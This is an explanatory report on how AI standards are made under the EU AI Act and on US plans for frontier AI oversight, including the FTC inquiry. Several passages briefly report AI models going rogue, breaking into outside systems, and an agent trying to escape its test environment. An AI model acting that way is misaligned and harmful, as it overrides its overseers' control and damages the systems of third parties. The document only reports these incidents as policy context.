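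In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They cannot vote and do not draft, but they explain the law to the experts and point out problems that would lead the Commission to reject a standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

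Many companies already used ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and hoped it would count under the Act. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall purpose differ from the Act's. The standard deals largely with risks to an organization's own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a biased hiring tool could be a minor risk to the company using it but a serious risk to the applicants it rejects.

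The Commission cannot rewrite a harmonised standard, so it has less power over the text than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. It can refuse to publish a reference to the standard, or publish one with restrictions. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a published standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### How two court cases brought standards into EU law

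In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of the crushed stone beneath a Dublin youth centre after the building cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, monitored the work and published a reference to it.

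Because the Court relied on the Commission's supervision, the Commission had to make sure it was actually supervising. It revised its template for requesting standards, wrote guidance for the officials who check them, and moved references to standards into the legislation section of the Official Journal. American courts have similarly required a government agency to supervise any private body that makes binding rules.

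*Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024) arose after the Commission refused to give two nonprofits copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. It refused partly to protect the copyright of the standards bodies, whose national members sell the texts. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the law was more important.

The ruling could eventually affect the independence of the standards bodies. At a March hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), one speaker said the case law requires standards to be "public, free, and accessible". National bodies that lost much of their income from selling standards would need more money from members or governments, who could expect more influence in return.

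### The power to write common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission replace a missing standard with "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of compliance. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that deals inadequately with fundamental rights or does not match the request. It must also show that the Official Journal does not reference a suitable standard and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable time.

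The European Commission's *Article 41* requires the Commission to tell a committee of member states' representatives that it considers the conditions met, and to get the committee's approval for the specifications. A company that does not follow the specifications must justify that its alternative is at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard later covers the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the specifications.

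The European Commission had wanted more freedom to write specifications itself. Its original proposal, summarized in its *Standards, Conformity Assessment, Certificates, Registration* (2021), would have let it do so whenever it found the existing standards insufficient.

CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline, which meets one of the conditions for the Commission to adopt common specifications. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Under a recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex, the Commission should consider before taking over whether technical complexity caused a delay. It would also need many of the same scarce experts, which is a practical reason to hold back. The threat of common specifications still gives the Commission bargaining power, because CEN and CENELEC would lose control of the text.

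### Taking votes away from companies

The third recognized standards body, ETSI, works mainly on telecommunications. Companies join it directly, and those with higher turnover get more votes. In February 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing countries.

Regulation 2022/2480 reduced companies' influence over standards the Commission requests. Since July 2023, only national standards bodies have been able to decide whether to accept a request, start the projects needed to carry it out, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. National bodies already voted on ETSI's formal European standards, so companies lost the most influence at the start of the process, when members decide what to work on.

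The regulation also applies to CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023) explains that only members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may take the reserved decisions. The British, Swiss and Turkish bodies are still members but therefore lost their votes on requested standards.

Legislators gave two reasons for the proposal: public control and balance among private interests. According to the recitals on EU Monitor, standards bodies working on EU requests should take account of the "interests, policy objectives and values of the Union" and represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups fairly. Parliament approved the proposal by 626 votes to 4, as Parltrack records.

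US trade officials objected that the EU was making it harder for foreign companies to take part. Supporters of ETSI could also argue that direct membership had made its mobile phone standards successful worldwide. A third objection is that the change achieved less than promised, because many national standards bodies are private associations with strong industry membership. A company that lost its vote in ETSI can still ask several national bodies to appoint its engineers to a committee.

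The Commission then left ETSI out of the AI request, although ETSI had been working on AI security since 2019. This fits the Commission's complaint about corporate votes, but the decision may have been partly practical, because CEN and CENELEC already had an AI committee at work. In January 2026 ETSI published a European standard with 13 principles for securing AI systems, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. National standards organizations approved it six months before JTC 21's first standard for the Act appeared. But the Commission had not requested ETSI's standard under the AI Act, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of compliance with the Act.

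### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. A questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which the Commission cited to the Ombudsman, put academics, public authorities, civil society and "independents" at more than half. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because a self-employed consultant could be classed as an independent in the questionnaire and as part of industry in the campaign group's count. The questionnaire may also have missed experts who did not reply.

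Outsiders cannot easily tell who controls the standards. The minutes of the standards committee, JTC 21, are not public, its membership list does not show who employs each expert, and the code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing one another's affiliations. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for this information, it replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no record of affiliations. However, five officials in the Commission's AI Office have access to JTC 21's online folders.

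The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. The Commission later argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes, because a standard is not part of EU law until the Official Journal contains a reference to it. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho replied in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on such documents. By the time a standard becomes law, however, the experts have made most of the important choices. These include discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights, as an earlier letter from the European Ombudsman pointed out. For instance, deciding how many errors a hiring tool may make about one group of applicants is not a purely technical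 matter.

On November 27, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding.

The Commission funds some groups to counterbalance industry. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and €1.65 million to a group representing small businesses. These sums cover all standards work, not only AI. The funding has brought real influence, since the small-business group leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. But it also means that the main critics of industry in the standards process depend on the Commission for money.

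### Missed deadlines and the fast track

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the AI standards by April 30, 2025. A later presentation to the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, projected the first ones for the second half of 2026, although the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply that August. It explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and that many of the experts had never drafted one before. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise.

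On September 30, 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which the national bodies sit, postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to another issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an "exceptional package of measures".

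National bodies normally vote on a standard twice, once during the public comment period and again on the final text. One fast-track measure lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without the second vote if the first succeeds. A national body might therefore approve a draft on the understanding that the committee would fix a serious flaw, then have no chance to vote against the published version if the committee didn't fix it.

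The other measure gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. Several project leaders protested that this abandoned consensus, and MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported their objection to "handpicked experts". CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus. According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say*, CEN and CENELEC answered that the departure from consensus was exceptional.

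The Commission supported the fast track but did not order it. It had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, and it could threaten to write common specifications or guidance if they failed. The national bodies, whose role the 2022 regulation was meant to strengthen, then gave up one of their votes to save time.

Even this was too slow, so the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay was meant to allow time for standards and other support.

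The private committee's slow work had therefore helped give companies 16 more months before the main rules applied to recruitment software. There is no good evidence that company experts delayed the work on purpose, and inexperience and complexity are enough to explain the delay. But companies that wanted more time had little reason to hurry. Linking a law's start date to the work of people it regulates creates this incentive, even if nobody acts on it.

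The Commission also wants to revise the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting. It considers slow standard-setting one of the ten worst barriers to trade within the EU, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body for workplace safety standards. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reported that the Commission planned to present a proposal at the end of September 2026 as part of a "European Product Act". Parliament and the Council would both have to approve it, so the 2012 regulation still applies to the AI standards.

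ANEC, a consumer group, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards and to set up a permanent team of specialists to do it. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* also reports ANEC's warning that faster procedures must not make standard-setting less inclusive. ANEC has good reason to want both, because a consumer group's experts have more influence in a slow process with many rounds of comments than in a small drafting group.

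### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These developers must document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that developers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards are ready.

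The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code, rather than letting companies write it themselves. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

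Campaigners complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts and used them to weaken the text. Some developers thought it was still too strict. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The other five members of the Frontier Model Forum signed, as did the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

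On August 1, 2025, the Commission and a board of national representatives found the code adequate, meaning it covered the relevant duties. A signatory that follows it can therefore use it as evidence of compliance. This evidence is weaker than the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that has not signed can show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

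The version of Article 56 adopted in 2024 also allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" if a committee of member states agreed. The Act does not define that phrase. Formal approval probably would not have forced Meta to follow the code, since the Act lets developers choose other means of compliance, but it would have made the code harder for courts and national authorities to disregard. It would also have given opponents an official act to challenge in court. The August 2025 finding of adequacy was not a formal approval.

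The Commission can also influence the code by explaining what it means. Commitment 8 requires developers of the most capable models to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for dividing that work into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A cautious company will read the report closely, even though it does not change the code, because the department that published it includes the office that enforces the Act.

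| | Harmonised standard | Common specifications | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Experts in JTC 21 | The Commission | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office |
| Who decides its legal status? | The Commission | The Commission, with a committee of member states | The Commission and a board of national representatives |
| What does a company gain by following it? | A presumption of compliance | A presumption of compliance | A recognized way to show compliance |
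| What if a company does not follow it? | It must prove compliance itself | It must justify an equivalent solution | It must show compliance another way |

### A check on industry or a loss of independence?

So far the Commission's involvement looks more like a correction than political pressure. It gave a technical reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, and its checklist for judging standards is public. Without the Commission's involvement, the companies with the most engineers to spare would probably have had even more influence over the standards. There is no public sign that the Commission has punished CEN or CENELEC for a standard it disliked.

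However, little would stop a future Commission from using the same powers differently. It requests the standards, watches the drafting, decides on their legal effect, can replace them, and helps fund both the standards bodies and their critics. It also enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission that wanted lenient standards to help European companies compete could tell JTC 21's experts that their drafts were too demanding to be accepted. Member states and Parliament could object once a standard had legal effect, but they would have trouble finding out what officials had asked for.

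The Commission has also left industry with influence over the standards. Regulation 2022/2480 gave the deciding votes to national standards bodies, each with a recognized monopoly in its country, much as in Schmitter's corporatist model. But company engineers still write much of the text, and the Commission considers their participation necessary.

Publishing the names of the experts' employers and the minutes of meetings would expose pressure from both companies and officials. CEN and CENELEC have some reason for secrecy, since experts may speak more freely in private and the organizations earn money from the finished standards. But they could name the experts' employers, and consultants' clients, without revealing who said what or releasing the text of any standard.

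## What has become of the plans for an American frontier AI standards body?

In early December 2026, the United States still had no officially backed standards body for frontier AI. A draft White House order to create one had stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private body instead, which had apparently not launched. The Trump administration has mostly left that plan alone. It has pressured individual AI companies through an investigation and an unpublished process for reviewing models before release, and it has drawn six companies into a voluntary accord that the White House runs.

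| Date | Event | Lever | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The government rewrites the agreement for members of its AI consortium | Legal status | Pressure to change research priorities |
| August 2026 | Officials finish a review framework and keep it secret | Approval, in practice | Pressure on developers |
| By September 2026 | The draft order for a public-private body stalls | Official recognition, never granted | Indifference or successful lobbying |
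| September 2026 | Three companies plan a private body | None | Encouragement without legal backing |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Representative role | Support for audits, indifference to a shared body |
| October 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force announces an incident-reporting mandate | None over a shared body | Pressure on developers |
| October 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents and testimony | Legal liability | Pressure on companies; effect on evaluators unclear |
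| By November 2026 | Staff of the government's testing centre report informally to the White House | Control of a government body | Closer control, for unclear reasons |

### The government's own consortium

The government already had a shared body of its own, a consortium that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, started in February 2024 to support the new US AI Safety Institute. More than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits joined, including the Frontier Model Forum. Each member signed a research agreement describing the expertise it would contribute. The consortium could not impose rules on anyone, but NIST wrote the agreement and could redirect the group's work by changing it.

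NIST revised its agreement with members in March 2025, *Wired* reported that month. The new agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members. NIST also asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and dropped work on tracing where digital content comes from.

The new terms are fairly good evidence of political pressure, because they closely followed the new administration's views and NIST did not claim that the old research had failed. But the government is entitled to choose what its own research programme studies, and the Biden administration also made a political choice when it included fairness. Members could also leave, or continue the research elsewhere. The change would have been more serious if the consortium had been the only place where companies and outside researchers could work on these problems together.

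In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

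Neither new name changed the centre's legal powers. Its lack of money and leadership probably weakened it more than the renaming did. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also run the centre since then.

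Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could soften or hide findings that would embarrass AI companies. Others think a centre closer to the president would get more attention and perhaps more money.

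The centre had already stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why. The new reporting arrangement therefore probably did not cause the halt, although both could reflect the same wish to keep test results inside the government. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders also have no document to check. If the White House had taken over the centre by written order, Congress could at least have read the order and asked who was allowed to change a finding.

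This matters to private bodies because developers give the centre access to their models voluntarily. A company that thinks its test results will reach the president's advisers might share less with the centre, or share more in the hope of winning favour. Either would make the centre's results a less reliable basis for any standard an industry body wants to write.

### The unpublished review framework

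In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to set up a process for identifying frontier models. Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies.

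Officials had finished the framework by August 3 and briefed a handful of companies the next day. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told those companies the framework would not be published. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments. The last question affects developers that also let the British government test their models.

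Such a review can be useful because a model that finds unknown flaws in bank or power company software could do serious damage in its first week on the market, and 30 days would give officials some time to warn those companies. Officials have reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the thresholds that make a product subject to those controls, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while keeping its own methods classified. An AI framework could similarly publicly require a review of any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help, while keeping secret how officials would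 test for that ability.

The framework is officially voluntary. De Mooy argues that developers comply because resisting would be worse for them, and she says the process up to August had no published criteria or defined timelines. In the two months before officials finished the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for its first two weeks. The government had also approved a limited set of organizations for access without publishing how it chose them. A developer that saw this would have good reason to treat an invitation to a voluntary review as a requirement.

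The framework therefore works much like an approval requirement, at least for the companies that know about it. It does poorly on the tests of fair procedure because outsiders know of no criteria, no duty to give reasons and no appeal. The only published limit is the 30-day cap on government access, which doesn't restrict how long officials can discourage a release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

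Secrecy also puts developers who were not briefed at a disadvantage. Suppose a start-up that officials did not invite to the August briefing trains a model that is good at finding software flaws. The start-up cannot tell whether the framework covers the model, so it may not offer it for review. A larger competitor that attended knows what officials are looking for and can plan its release around their 30 days. Companies raised a similar concern with Semafor, warning that unbriefed developers might stay out because they knew too little.

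A private standards body would have a similar problem. It could write a good test for dangerous cyber capabilities, but the government's secret test might turn out to measure something else, and the body's members would have to satisfy both. If only some members had seen the framework, they would also have an advantage in any argument over what the body's test should contain.

Congress could replace the framework with public rules. According to De Mooy, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The proposed FRONTIER Act would also set public rules, using federally licensed assessors. Neither had become law by early December.

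### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The body would review the most capable models for 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary for developers at first and compulsory later.

The body's review would last as long as the government access allowed under Trump's June order. If the two ran at the same time, the proposal would add little delay. If the government waited for the body's report before starting its own tests, the two steps could delay a model's release by 60 days, in an industry where a leading model can lose its position within weeks.

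Starting with voluntary reviews would let the body find out which tests work before anyone had to pass them. It would also give the first members a large advantage. They would have a year or two to shape the tests around their own models and procedures before review became compulsory, and latecomers would then have to pass those tests.

Compulsion would need an act of Congress and, as with FINRA, a government agency to supervise the body. Hassabis's plan therefore describes two quite different institutions, first a voluntary body that would depend mainly on its members' goodwill and later a compulsory one that would depend much more on its supervisors.

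FINRA's funding and board would also be hard to copy for AI. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so the average firm provides about 0.03% of its fee income, and few could threaten it by refusing to pay. If six frontier developers shared an AI body's costs equally and one left after a harsh report, the body would have to dismiss about a sixth of its staff or charge the others more. Directors elected by six companies would also have closer ties to the firms they oversee than directors elected by thousands. Congress could address the funding problem with a compulsory levy, like the one that funds the accounting board, and both problems would be smaller if most directors came from outside the industry.

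### Why the draft executive order stalled

In 2026, the White House considered creating a public-private AI regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled before Trump signed it. There are two accounts of why.

The first account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the process stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Both had questioned the need for new AI regulation. The second, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), reports that the draft failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

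Both articles summarize the same report by The Information, so they are not independent evidence. The first describes successful lobbying, and the second describes officials who did not care enough or could not agree. These may be two sides of the same events, because officials who were unsure about the order could easily have turned against it once the heads of two of the country's largest companies had done so. Neither article suggests that the administration wanted to punish the three laboratories for their safety work.

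An executive order would have given the laboratories useful official recognition, but only part of what they wanted. It could have directed federal agencies to work with the new body, use its tests and perhaps, when buying software, prefer developers that followed them. Without a statute, it probably could not have forced Meta or anyone else to submit a model, and a later president could have cancelled it in a day.

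According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took a larger role. This encouraged the companies to cooperate but gave them no antitrust immunity. Meanwhile, another part of the administration was publicly criticizing their request for an exemption.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. News came on September 24 that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and that the body was tentatively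 named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李 gives the fullest description of the Authority's planned work. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how each laboratory should carry out the voluntary commitments it has already made, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

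The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the government's centre. Some members wanted it to add to the centre's tests because they thought the centre had too few resources for the growing amount of testing needed. That seems right for an office with $10 million a year. Shared testing could help both, since the Authority would have money and the centre has access to classified knowledge about weapons. But something could go unchecked if each assumed the other had tested for it.

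The companies modeled the plan on FINRA but left out compulsory membership, which gives FINRA much of its power. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have. Without a statute, it could publish the names of members that failed a test, or withdraw its approval of their auditors. Those penalties would work only if customers, insurers or investors took notice.

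Without the government, the Authority, like the Forum, would be almost wholly independent of the state but not of its founders. In Black's terms, it would be voluntary self-regulation with an element of coerced self-regulation, because the White House had made an industry agreement a condition of doing more itself.

The working group seems to have wanted acceptance from both political parties, judging by the people it considered for top positions. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.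 Nobody had yet approached some of these people, so the list shows the group's preferences and not who is willing to serve.

Christiano's case shows how hard it would be to find someone both expert and independent. His work with the government's centre would help the Authority coordinate with it, but his seat at the foundation would give the founders' rivals a reason to doubt the Authority's judgments about OpenAI. Few people understand these tests well, and many of those who do have worked for one of the companies or for the government.

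### Has the Authority launched?

One news aggregator has stated that the Authority formally launched in October 2026, but there appears to be no supporting announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and no report from an established news organization. An October launch would have been well ahead of the companies' reported target of the end of 2026 or early 2027. In late September, the body had no chief executive or membership rules and had not decided whether to run tests.

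Later coverage gives some further reason for doubt. The Associated Press article of November 8 on who checks the safety of AI models discusses the companies' use of outside evaluators but does not mention the Authority. The White House's December 3 list of deadlines for AI companies, as reported in the press, does not mention it either. These omissions are weak evidence, but a working standards body would have been relevant to both. As of early December, the Authority appears to have been planned but not yet launched.

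The companies may since have become more cautious. Consumers suing them under antitrust law already cite their talks as evidence of a conspiracy, and a formal launch would give the plaintiffs a founding document to examine. But a public document limited to test methods and incident reports might also help the companies' defence by showing that they had agreed on something other than a slowdown.

### The White House accord

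On September 29, five days after the plan for the Authority became public, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord with Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

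The accord had few deadlines at first. Officials met the signatories on December 3 and set more, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

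These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. In January, for example, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But the White House has not said what the auditors must examine, whether anyone will see their reports or what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

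The accord overlaps with the Authority's planned work, since both involve auditors and common safety standards. It could help the Authority by giving six large companies a reason to want qualified auditors. But the companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, when the Authority will at best have just opened, so the first auditors will start without its approval. If the Authority later set strict qualifications, its founders' own auditors might not meet them.

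The government's leverage in this case comes from choosing who represents the industry. The White House chose to deal directly with six companies and gave the Frontier Model Forum no seat. Four of the six signatories belong to the Forum, the exceptions being Nvidia and Musk's company. Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Executives with limited time will tend to go to the meetings where the White House sets deadlines. After the December meeting, the White House also announced that officials and companies had "reiterated" the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. That may well be true, but a standards body would normally publish such a technical judgment itself, with its reasons.

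There is no sign that officials designed the accord to harm the Forum or the Authority. Including Nvidia and Musk's company made the accord broader than either body, and a president can reasonably prefer to speak to chief executives in person. The evidence is consistent with officials supporting company audits but not caring whether the industry has a common body.

### The Super Intelligence Force

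Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a co-chair, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties group, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame AI safety as a matter of national security. He worries that this will justify secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The administration says the Force will also consult consumers and public interest groups, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

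In early October the Force announced that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix them. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the announcement followed Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems. She calls the announcement an industry-wide mandate but cites no law that would make it binding. A company that ignored it might face no direct penalty, but would be defying a group that includes the head of the FTC while the FTC is investigating the industry.

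Reporting incidents quickly is a good idea, and by October AI models had broken into enough outside systems to justify requiring it. Incident reporting was also one of the first tasks planned for the Authority, whose founders were still discussing how it should work. If the government's rule becomes the standard, the Authority will have less to decide. A national rule could be better than a private one because it would also cover developers that never joined the Authority. But companies would be reporting to people who might punish them, so they may describe an incident less frankly than they would to a technical body trying to learn from it.

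### The FTC investigation

An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating leading AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. If this refers to the July attack on Hugging Face, the investigation began at least two months before the plan for the Authority became public, so the FTC cannot have started it in response to the public plan.

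On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it could sue a company for deception if the company advertised a model as safe while its own staff were reporting that the safeguards failed. This is an ordinary use of consumer law and does not directly concern whether companies may write standards together.

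The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned in its filing for the share sale that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) interprets the demand as confirming that warning. The company also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

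The evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is mixed. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, and OpenAI had received the same kind of document request. But Anthropic was the only company the spokesperson named, and the timing was very bad for the company. The administration had also shut down Anthropic's models earlier in the year and had long accused the company of using safety to gain an advantage. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the scrutiny as unfair, although a company selling shares must warn investors about serious risks even when the government's concerns are justified.

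The FTC's interest in the evaluator METR matters more for self-regulation. Capelouto and Gold named METR as a subject of the investigation, and the agency reportedly planned to seek its testimony. In October, Curi's source said the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organizations, but did not name them. The FTC does not appear to have confirmed a demand to METR since then.

The FTC has a legitimate reason to question an evaluator such as METR, which has seen models that the public has not and may know whether a company's safety claims matched its test results. Such questioning does not necessarily mean that the FTC suspects METR of wrongdoing. However, an evaluator depends on companies' willingness to show it their unreleased models and internal records. If a laboratory gave METR transcripts of an agent trying to escape its test environment, and the FTC later obtained METR's notes,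 the laboratory's lawyers would probably advise it to put less in writing next time or give the evaluator less access. The FTC must generally keep such material confidential, but it can use it in a lawsuit against the laboratory.

Legal costs would also be much harder on a nonprofit than on OpenAI. METR is larger than GARM, the two-person advertising alliance, but its researchers would have less time to test models if they had to collect documents for the FTC. The investigation could therefore weaken independent evaluation even if the FTC doesn't intend it to.

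### Objections from industry and civil society

Meta and Nvidia objected to a public-private regulator but signed the accord. These positions are consistent if they were opposed to a body with power over them, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and write its own controls. Both also had commercial reasons to object. Meta competes with the three laboratories that wanted the regulator, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains large models, so it would lose sales if rules slowed training. Their objection may still have been sound, since a regulator designed by three leading companies could well have favoured those companies.

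The private Authority has not removed that problem. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. But the Authority would define which models count as frontier models, and a more capable open model could fall within its rules later, after the Authority's founders had written the tests. An auditor might, for instance, ask a developer to show that it can withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI can do this by switching off access, but an open-source developer cannot do it once people have downloaded the files. The same concern applies to smaller developers such as the Canadian company Cohere, which sells models to businesses and might have to prove its safety to customers using a standard that its largest competitors wrote.

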